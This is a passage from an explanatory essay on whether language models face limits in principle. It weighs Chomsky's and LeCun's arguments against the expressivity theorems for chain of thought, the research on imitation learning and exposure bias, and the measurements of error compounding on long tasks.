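The theses at the bottom of the table are about what models are, and Chomsky did not expect better performance to refute them. He told Polychroniou that with twice the data and another trillion parameters "the simulation of behavior will improve", and that engineers might well build systems that surpass human performance. But he ruled out that this kind of system could match human competence or shed light on it. His reason, that models do just as well with impossible languages, is a factual claim. If experiments show that models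 do worse with those languages, he needs another reason, even though no test score could refute the conclusion directly.

### Replies before and after the stroke

Soon after the essay appeared, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models had learned grammar without the methods that some linguists considered necessary. Chomsky responded in April 2023, in the interview with Mirfakhraie. He called the models' need for enormous amounts of data a minor flaw, which made it absurd to treat them as accounts of how children learn. The major flaw, he said, was their success with impossible languages, which made treating them that way impossible in principle. He called it obvious that such systems cannot shed light on how humans acquire language, but he cited no experiment on impossible languages.

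In May Chomsky said that anyone who proposes a model as a theory of language must show that it fails on impossible languages. That is a reasonable demand to make of Piantadosi, but Chomsky still has to support his own assertion that the models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

Bever and colleagues published new examples in December 2023. "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is hungry or that dinner is served, but they reported that ChatGPT recognized only the second meaning. It did find an ambiguity when they changed "chicken" to "children". They wrote that within a statistical approach "such errors cannot be diagnosed nor fixed". This claim is much stronger than "may well", and a later model that reliably handles new sentences of this kind would count against it.

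Chomsky had a massive stroke in June 2023, as his wife confirmed a year later in ABC News' *Linguist and activist Noam Chomsky hospitalized in his wife's native country*. TIME relayed a Brazilian newspaper's report that he had difficulty speaking. Neither he nor his two co-authors appear to have responded publicly to the training experiments that followed. But Andrea Moro, who had written a book with Chomsky, repeated the claim about impossible languages with other colleagues in the journals Cortex and Nature. Manova objected in *A reply to Moro et alia's claim* that neither piece identified a model that had produced such a language.

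## The case that no barrier in principle has been shown

Critics of LeCun and Chomsky argue that predicting text does not limit a model to a low level of ability, and computer scientists have proved that a program writing one token at a time can carry out any efficient computation. Chomsky's critics also argue that models have learned grammar without the inborn constraints he considered necessary.

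### Predicting text and modeling its source

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended next-word prediction in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Suppose there are five suspects. A model that uses only the list of suspects can give each a probability of 0.2, for a training penalty of 1.61. A model that also uses the clues might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. Training therefore favors any change inside the network that helps it use the clues.

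The incentive is real but small. The name is one of perhaps 100,000 tokens in the novel, and a model could get part of the same reward by using a crude rule such as "suspect the least likely person".

Sutskever's general argument was that a network can compress text really well only by representing whatever produced it. Prediction is tied to compression because a model's probabilities can serve as a code in which likely texts are short. If a model gives "The kettle is hot." a probability of five in a million, the sentence takes about 18 bits, and better prediction shortens the code. He called text "a projection of the world" and pointed out that models trained on text alone still place red closer to orange than to blue. He granted that vision teaches such things faster and adds some that text does not capture, but he thought a model could compensate with more text, so he did not consider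 the lack of vision a barrier. A person hears a billion or two words in a lifetime and needs other senses, while a model can read trillions.

This only partly answers LeCun's claim about physical knowledge. He chose facts that he thought nobody bothers to write down, but people often write about which colors resemble each other.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that even a perfect model of people might be limited to what people can do. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with far greater insight would do. Even if no such person existed, the model could extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people, though "not indefinitely".

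Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (April 2023) that writing a text can be much easier than predicting it. Someone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model predicting that text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are large enough, no known method could do this in a reasonable time. Scientific papers pose a similar problem because they report results that the researchers could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts.

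A commenter on the post agreed that the training task sets no ceiling at human level but rejected Yudkowsky's reasoning. The commenter argued that people would also profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. What a limited system learns also depends on its design and resources, so the difficulty of its task is weak evidence of its abilities. Yudkowsky replied that he had only been answering the argument that imitating human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. The two agreed that this argument fails, but that leaves open how far any particular model will get.

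### Why one step is not enough

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. Each of its layers updates every position in the text at once, using information from other positions, and the number of layers does not depend on the text's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this design can compute and compares it to a circuit that can grow wider but not deeper as the input grows.

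A transformer that must answer immediately has trouble with problems that require many steps in order. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a written list of swaps. This requires remembering only where the ball is now, so a finite-state machine, one of the simplest kinds of computer, can do it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer answering at once cannot simulate every such machine on inputs of unlimited length, even with ideal parameters. It can handle short lists, but any given network fails once the list is long enough. The proof places these transformers in TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits, and relies on the standard but unproved assumption that some finite-state machines lie outside it.

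LeCun was therefore right that a fixed amount of computation per token is a real limit. But a model that may write before it answers can note the ball's position after each swap, so it never has to follow more than one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate tokens:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What the model can then compute |
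|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Little more |
| n | 1,000 | Any finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". Merrill and Sabharwal's main result places CoT(t), the problems solvable with t intermediate tokens, between two classes defined by running time:

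TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right.

The left-hand side means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what a square on the tape now holds, the transformer looks back for the latest token that records a write to that square, so the text serves as the memory. This works because generation never deletes a token, which is also the starting point of LeCun's argument about errors.

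The proof assumes small changes to the standard transformer and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens. It also assumes that every step is correct, so it can't be used to rebut LeCun's error formula. Merrill and Sabharwal add that very long chains probably take too much computation to be practical on a large model, and that they proved only what a transformer can represent. Parameters that make the computation work exist, but training may never find them.

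LeCun may also be right that working through tokens is wasteful and that internal reasoning is more efficient. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results on looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly without writing any tokens. With the same number of repetitions, they can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, and when that number is small, they can do more.

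### Learning from worked steps

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved a result about learning, not just representation, for linear predictors, which score each candidate token by a weighted sum of the input and pick the token with the highest score. A linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one of these two bits is 1" in a single step, but it can if it first writes an intermediate token h, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if the sum of the two bits minus 2h is at least 1. Longer chains of such steps can compute anything that a Turing machine computes efficiently.

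Learning becomes easier too, because the training text contains the correct value of every intermediate step. The model can then learn a series of simple problems instead of one very hard one. Suppose the task is to tell whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Variants of the usual training method need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n when the training data contains only inputs and answers. A linear predictor learns the task efficiently if the training text also includes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n.

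Malach's proof allows for mistakes during learning. For a chain of 1,000 tokens to go wrong at most 1% of the time, the proof requires an error rate of at most 0.001% per token, which the model reaches by training on more examples.

Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention on written-out multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, against a reported 5.3% for GPT-4. He concluded that much of the power of language models comes from predicting the next token rather than from the transformer.

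The theorem's most important condition is a suitable dataset. Malach proves that one exists by taking a program that already computes the function and recording its steps. He concedes that such data may be costly or impossible to get. He also writes that if any computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do so from appropriate data. But his method cannot produce that data for abilities that nobody knows how to program. Ordinary text often leaves out the intermediate steps, and the theorem does not cover what a model learns from such text.

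### A theorem on the other side

Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), two years before LeCun showed his formula, that autoregressive models do have limits that no amount of training data or computing power in training can remove. Their proof uses the difference in difficulty between writing text and predicting it, which Yudkowsky later described.

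Some texts consist of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" and then 1101. Checking a complete text is easy, but to predict the first digit after the formula, a model must determine whether any solution begins with a 1. A model that could always do this could solve the satisfiability problem, for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. Lin and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption of this kind, that no autoregressive model of reasonable size can give the right probabilities for all such texts, or even come within a constant factor of them.

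Lin and colleagues showed that energy-based models escape this limit. Such a model scores a whole text at once, as LeCun's proposed system scores a whole answer. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an autoregressive model gives up that global score in exchange for exact training and the ability to produce a text in a single pass. An energy-based model can recognize a good answer but still has to search for one. In Lin and colleagues' pilot experiments, energy-based models predicted new text worse than comparable autoregressive ones, though a hybrid of the two did slightly better than the autoregressive model alone.

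The theorem covers models that produce only the visible text. Lin and colleagues wrote that hidden intermediate symbols add considerable power, but only if they come before the text they are meant to help with; symbols added at the end contribute nothing. Reasoning models meet this condition because they write their working before the answer.

Even with polynomially many intermediate tokens, a model cannot always find a solution to a given formula, assuming that satisfiability has no efficient algorithm. The same is true of every other efficient program, including a planner with a world model. Lin and colleagues therefore found a real impossibility, but it gives LeCun's alternative no advantage at finding answers.

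### Piantadosi and Katzir

None of these theorems addresses Chomsky's main objection, that even a capable language model would explain nothing about human language. Steven Piantadosi challenged that objection in his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language." He argued that the models learn syntax from text without built-in grammatical principles, which undercuts the claim that a learner must start with such principles. They learn syntax and meaning together, using probabilities that Chomsky had dismissed as useless to linguistics. Piantadosi also regarded the models as serious scientific theories, because they are precise enough to run and to test on almost any sentence. He acknowledged that they are trained on far more language than a child hears, and expected research on smaller datasets to show how much that matters.

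The linguist Roni Katzir replied the same year that language models are engineering tools and make poor theories of human linguistic cognition. A theory of human language should explain why children learn from so little and why the world's languages share certain features. It should also separate competence from performance, and ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones. Katzir argued that the models do none of this. These shortcomings would not matter in an engineering tool, which only has to work, but a theory of people has to match their limitations as well as their abilities.

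Piantadosi's strongest argument requires only one example. If a system without built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from text, built-in grammar is not necessary for learning that rule from that much text. It may still be necessary for learning the rule from the much smaller amount of language a child receives. Katzir's reply is a strong objection to Piantadosi's larger claim that the models are good theories of human language. But it is not a reason to expect a limit on what the models can do, since a system can be a bad model of people and still outperform them.

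### Brown and LeCun

LeCun defended his view against Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research group on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, in Pioneer Works' debate *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. The recording, *Do LLMs Understand?*, came out on December 23, 2025. Asked whether language models understand, Brown answered yes and LeCun "sort of", according to an unsigned TeamDay summary also titled *Do LLMs Understand?*.

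Brown compared training to evolution, The Decoder reported. Evolution rewards only offspring and still produced complex organisms, so training that rewards only good prediction could also produce complex abilities. LeCun replied that this works for a finite vocabulary but not for the endless possibilities of the physical world.

Brown pointed to models that had solved new Mathematical Olympiad problems, and to research that found circuits for arithmetic inside networks that nobody had programmed to calculate. LeCun did not dispute these achievements but objected to the amount of data they required. A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes by sight in some 16,000 waking hours, and already understands that unsupported objects fall. Nobody had yet used models trained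 on that much text to build a robot that could clear a dinner table.

Brown answered that speed of learning is the wrong measure. A cat walks within a week and a human child needs a year, but the cat does not end up more intelligent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played far more games than any grandmaster has, and became stronger than all of them. Brown saw no sign that progress was leveling off.

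Brown's reply shows that slow learning need not limit how good a system eventually becomes, as long as the data do not run out. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed by playing against itself. Nobody has a comparable supply of experience for household robots, so LeCun's point about data remains a serious practical objection there. But it does not show that a token predictor could never learn household tasks from enough recordings.

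### From "not ruled out" to "enough"

The failure of LeCun's and Chomsky's arguments does not show that scaling alone will succeed. Malach's theorem applies to linear predictors, which nobody expects to match people at any size, so it cannot be the reason to expect stronger models to succeed. The theorems about transformers concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models have a fixed maximum. These theorems also set no limit on how much training it could take to find the right parameters.

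Sutskever did not claim that scale would be enough. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he said that next-token prediction would go very far but that this exact approach was probably not the final form of general intelligence. The same month, he told Huang that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making the models useful. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he described a move from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research", because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

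## Whether errors must compound exponentially

According to LeCun's formula, the chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length, as (1 − e)ⁿ. This conclusion follows if no later token can repair an error and the risk of error per token never falls below some fixed level above zero. Critics dispute both premises, and research on imitation learning, much of it older than the formula, bears on them.

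### When the product goes to zero

If e counts only unrecoverable errors, and eₜ is the risk of one at token t when the answer can still be saved, the chance of a correct answer is exactly

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

even if the errors are not independent. What happens as n grows depends on the sum of the risks. For small risks the product is close to exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single risk is 100%, the product settles at some value above zero. In each row below, the risk at the first token is 1%:

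| Risk at token t | Correct after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/√t | 83% | 54% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the risk of an error at token t is 0.01/t, the chance of an error-free output still approaches zero, but it takes about 10³⁰ tokens to fall to half. The exponential decline LeCun described requires the risk to stay above some fixed positive level, as it does in the top row.

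Whether the risk of error at each step falls as the model writes depends partly on the task. In a proof, choosing the method may be the only hard step, and once the model has chosen correctly, there is less left to get wrong. In a directory of a thousand towns, the last entry needs as many new facts as the first, so there is no obvious reason for the risk to fall.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so ordinary sampling always carries some risk of error. That alone does not set a floor on the risk, which could keep shrinking toward zero, as 0.01/t² does when the token position t grows. There is some evidence that training leaves models with inaccurate probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained models of about GPT-2's size on a million texts generated by another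 network, so that the true probability of every text was known. The models gave too little probability to genuine texts, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed ones. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. This supports LeCun's view that training cannot bring e to zero, at least for small models, but it does not show whether the risk falls as a text goes on.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves an exponential bound from two explicit assumptions. The first is that later tokens never bring an answer closer to the right one, and the second is that the risk of a token that ruins the answer is at least some fixed positive number at every step. Majumdar attributes this minimum risk to ambiguity in the task, meaning that the prompt does not fully determine the correct answer. That reason doesn't apply to arithmetic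 or formal proofs, which Majumdar classes as fully determined by the question. Under the theorem, a different wording with the same meaning is not an error.

### Slips that a model can correct

Suppose a model calculating 17 times 24 writes that 17 times 20 is 350, then corrects this to 340 and ends with 408. The corrected mistake does not count toward e. If a model corrects most of its mistakes, e is far below the rate of visible mistakes, and using the visible rate in the formula makes the forecast much too pessimistic.

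A simple model with two states, on track and off track, shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability 0.01, and one that is off track returns with probability 0.1. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the probability p of being on track satisfies 0.01 × p = 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives p = 10/11. If the system starts on track, the probability that it is on track after n steps is 10/11 + (1/11) × 0.89ⁿ.

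| Steps | On track, with recovery | Correct under LeCun's formula, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.004% |

Even with recovery, the chance of taking 1,000 steps without a slip is 0.004%. Recovery makes the system more likely to end on track, but about one run in 11 still finishes with an uncorrected mistake.

Exponential decline also persists when a system can recover from some errors but not all. Suppose that one slip in 1,000 is fatal, such as an irreversible payment to the wrong account. The chance of avoiding a fatal slip then halves about every 76,000 steps. LeCun's formula is right about this system if e is the rate of fatal slips, but the decline matters only for very long tasks.

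*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* proposes fitting both curves, with and without recovery from errors, to real systems' success rates at different output lengths. The test would use models whose output can be verified by a program such as the proof checker Lean. If the curve with recovery fits better, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive models and other kinds.

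In the 2023 online discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had already pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. A supporter of LeCun accepted this for factual errors but made a different argument. If a model's probabilities differ from those of human writers by some fixed average amount per token, the probability that a human would write the model's text falls exponentially with length, relative to text that people actually wrote. The model would then have to continue text unlike anything it was trained on.

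The mathematics of that claim is sound, but it does not show that the text is bad. Dickens's novels would be exponentially improbable under an accurate model of Jane Austen's prose, but that does not mean they are full of mistakes. The post's author similarly replied that each continuation needs to make sense, but the whole text need not be one that a person would probably have written.

A program outside the model can also correct its errors. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that compounding errors show only that a model may fail to carry out a plan, and that it may still have learned a good one. If so, a program that detects an error, goes back and tries another token could help the model carry out the plan.

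Such a program needs a checker for unfinished answers, and learned checkers make mistakes too. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, proved that if a program uses a checker's scores only to choose the next token, even small errors in the scores can build up with length and ruin the result. They then changed the procedure so that it sometimes deletes a token, which turns generation into a random walk up and down the tree of possible answers. They proved that, for a broad class of checker errors, this walk still reaches complete answers in the right proportions, and the quality of the output does not degrade with length.

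Researchers who accept LeCun's diagnosis have used the same remedy. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Chinese company SenseTime, describes early mistakes as spreading irreversibly through a chain of reasoning. But the team kept the autoregressive model and trained it with a procedure that erases and regenerates any segment in which the model's probabilities show unusual uncertainty. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% with this training, against 41.4% with the best of four other reinforcement learning methods. The gain is modest, but it didn't require the major redesign of the model that LeCun had thought necessary.

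### What happens to a learner that only imitates

The worry about unfamiliar text is older than today's language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied machines that learn a task from recordings of an expert. For example, a car might be trained on recordings of a good driver's trips, which show the middle of the lane because good drivers stay there. If the car drifts toward the edge of the road, its view no longer matches anything in the recordings, so it is more likely to steer wrongly and drift further.

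Let ε be the car's error rate in situations like those in the recordings, and T the number of steps. If the car always recovers immediately, it makes about Tε mistakes. If its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the trip, the expected number can grow as T²ε. With an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, the car averages 0.1 mistakes in the first case and about 5 in the second. In the second case, a trip ten times as long can lead to up to a hundred times as many mistakes.

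This growth is quadratic and refers to the number of mistakes that follow the first, while LeCun's formula gives the probability that a fatal mistake happens at all. Both depend on whether the learner can recover from a mistake.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections too. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided a single wrong action does limited damage.

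LeCun's supporter in the 2023 discussion knew this work but thought it could not solve the problem for language models, because they would need a collection of their own mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet, that would probably never exist. The supporter attributed the problem to training by pure imitation rather than to autoregression. Reinforcement learning has since provided part of the missing training, because a reasoning model trains on answers it wrote itself, including its mistakes. Nobody has to write the corrections if a program can check the final answer, although for many tasks no program can.

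Later theory has also weakened the case against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the quadratic growth came partly from how earlier researchers had measured and trained their learners. Those researchers typically counted wrong actions one step at a time. Language models are instead trained with penalties that sum, over a whole text, to the negative log probability of that text. Training therefore fits the distribution of complete texts, even though it proceeds token by token.

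From this, Foster and colleagues derived a guarantee that does not depend on length. It requires that some setting of the model's parameters would match the expert exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the score for a complete performance has a fixed maximum. Longer examples then contain more steps to learn from, which offsets the extra chances to fail. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. In small language experiments, length made little difference, though the results were less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues also found that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the expert acts partly at random and every step earns its own reward.

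The most demanding of these conditions is that the model can match its source exactly, and no model of finite size is likely to match everything people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), which cites LeCun's argument, analyzes what happens when the match is inexact. It measures the gap between the model's distribution over whole texts and the source's by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. If the best available model has a gap of 0.00001, next-token training on texts of 1,000 tokens may return a model with a gap on the order of 0.01. The gap can grow in proportion to length, and the paper proves that no training objective that adds up a penalty for each token can avoid this. A different method can avoid it in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

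This result is the best theoretical support for LeCun's argument, since it links next-token training itself to a loss of quality as length increases. But that loss grows in proportion to length, not exponentially. It also depends on how well the best available model fits, so a larger model that fits better starts from a smaller gap.

Reinforcement learning may depend less on how closely the model imitates its source than on whether it is likely enough to produce a good answer within a reasonable number of attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this property coverage and proves that next-token training can achieve it without the dependence on length that affects the usual training loss. The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters. With the standard training procedure, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, coverage still depends on length.

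### Measurements on early models

Language models train on human text but in use continue text they wrote themselves, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues measured it in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), using the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue, up to 512 tokens in all. They used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for an ideal writer, and defined error as the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities.

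The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, and how much faster depended on how the program picked tokens. Always taking the most probable token gave 61% more error than a model without exposure bias would have made. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step, gave 70% more, and random sampling gave between 25% and 49% more, depending on the settings. Taking the most probable token often made the model repeat itself, in one case with the same sentence about a naval blockade, and a little randomness helped to stop the repetition.

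Errors did accumulate, but far less than in the theoretical worst case. Over 512 steps, the worst case is 512 times the minimum accumulated error, and Arora and colleagues measured at most 1.7 times the minimum. They also found that perplexity tracked the average error per step almost perfectly but was only weakly related to accumulated error, so a model with good perplexity may still accumulate errors as it generates text.

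He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached a milder conclusion with a small transformer trained on Wikipedia. They compared how well the model continued human-written openings with how well it continued its own. The scores differed by less than 1%, with no clear trend as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. The model could also write passable text after an opening whose words they had shuffled. Arora and colleagues tested their own model on much longer texts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

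These experiments use models far weaker than current ones and measure resemblance to human text, not correctness. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on repetitive tasks with a single right answer. At lengths of about 10 to 300 letters or digits, accuracy stopped following the single exponential curve that a constant e would produce. The paper attributes this to errors that affect one another across the output.

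### If only a few tokens are decisive

LeCun's formula gives every token the same risk, yet most tokens in an ordinary text are easy. After "The capital of France", the word "is" carries almost no risk, and the next word carries nearly all of it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest:

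P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non, the error rate of the easy tokens, to approach zero as context accumulates. Reliability then depends on how fast k grows. The table assumes a 1% risk at each key token and none elsewhere:

| Number of key tokens | Correct after 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| √n | 73% | 37% |
| log₂ n | 90% | 87% |
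| Never more than 20 | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues propose the last three patterns. To support the idea that key tokens are few, they cite Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. But if the share stays fixed at 9%, the decline is still exponential, only slower, as in the top row. To avoid exponential decline, the share has to shrink as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, reasoning that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for an essay with one thesis but much less so for a large computer program, where every new function requires new decisions.

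They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so they have not fitted their curves to data. The model is useful mainly because it shows how a realistic change to one assumption replaces exponential decline with a much slower decline.

A model can also fail because it gets a single decisive token wrong, without any compounding of errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. To choose the first step, the model must trace the path back from the goal, but after that it can look up which point comes next. During training the model always sees the correct beginning of the answer, so it learns the lookup and never learns to make the first choice. Both Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed the puzzle.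 With five paths, a model that guesses the first step succeeds 20% of the time, however long the paths are. Training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

### Whether autoregression is to blame

Because the chain rule holds for any distribution, an autoregressive model with exactly the right probabilities would reproduce an error-free source with e at zero throughout. Real models make errors because they have learned those probabilities imperfectly, and every other learned system is imperfect too. Rohatgi and colleagues, in their paper on backtracking, note that researchers have seen the same growth of errors over long horizons in robot planning, simulations of physical systems and learned solvers for the equations of physics. LeCun's proposed planner also predicts from its own predictions, so it is subject to the same problem.

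People accumulate errors too. A bookkeeper with a 0.1% chance of a mistake per entry has a 37% chance of making 1,000 entries without one. In double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper records each amount twice and compares the totals. This doesn't lower the error rate per entry, but it exposes many of the mistakes. LeCun's planner would similarly observe the world again after acting, then replan. A language model gets the same kind of feedback when it runs a program it wrote and reads the error message.

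Energy-based models seem to offer a cleaner way to avoid compounding errors because they score whole answers. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains the drawbacks of this approach. An autoregressive model turns its scores into probabilities by summing one term for each token in the vocabulary at every step. A model that scores whole texts would have to sum a term for every possible text, which is infeasible for all but the shortest texts. It can compare scores without computing probabilities, but a long answer still has many places for mistakes that the score doesn't reflect.

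In Miranda's view, autoregressive models have succeeded because developers reduced the rate of unrecoverable errors with more and better data, more computation and further training. As circumstantial evidence, Miranda notes that people had to supervise almost every step of a model's work in 2022, whereas by 2026 models routinely carried out many-step tasks. On this account, LeCun's formula still sets a limit at any given error rate, but it does not determine how low developers can bring that rate.

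## How reliable models have proved over long tasks

Researchers have measured how models' reliability falls as tasks get longer and how far developers have reduced the error rate. They first used arithmetic and puzzles, then long chains of very easy steps, and since 2025 they have used software tasks that take people hours.

### Arithmetic and puzzles in 2023

LeCun has cited an experiment from May 2023, two months after he first showed the formula. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem whose size they could vary. The models had to multiply numbers of up to five digits, work out from clues which person and which pet belonged in which house, and pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that were next to each other. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the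 largest. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications and on smaller sets of the other two problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but still failed on larger ones. Training it on the full working gave the same result. For multiplication, they also continued training long after accuracy had stopped improving, at a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per run, and the model still failed on larger problems.

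They also checked each step of the models' working. Wrong values came more often from applying a correct step to an earlier mistake than from a new mistake, as LeCun's argument would predict. But the models sometimes reached the correct answer despite mistakes in their working. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one error, possibly because the model had memorized many products.

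*Faith and Fate* also contains a proof that errors compound. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the greatest chance that a step starting from a wrong value arrives back at the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit falls exponentially toward c/(c + ε). If ε is 1%, the limit is 9% when c is 0.1% and 91% when c is 10%. The second figure is the same as in the earlier model of a system that can recover. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because a step with the wrong input gives the right output only by luck. That assumption suits a model that never rechecks its working, but without it, their conclusion that failure becomes almost certain does not follow.

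They concluded that telling an autoregressive model to work step by step cannot solve the problem. All three models they tested predate reasoning models, which developers train to work step by step. A current model that can run code could multiply large numbers exactly with a one-line program, but this would not test whether it can carry out a long calculation itself. Later researchers tested that ability with even simpler steps.

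### Small gains in accuracy, long gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from LeCun's formula but solved it for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps right with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is right on 80% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 3 steps. Raising its per-step accuracy to 90% extends this horizon to about 7 steps, and raising it to 99% extends it to 69. At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a gain from 99% to 99.5% adds another 69 steps. On a test of single steps, that gain would be only half a percentage point, and progress would seem to have stalled.

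LeCun used the formula to argue that long answers are bound to go wrong, while Sinha and colleagues used it to argue that small improvements in accuracy are worth paying for. Both conclusions follow from the formula, and which one matters depends on how quickly developers can lower the error rate. Sinha and colleagues presented the formula only as an aid to intuition, then tested its assumption that accuracy stays constant.

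### A running sum

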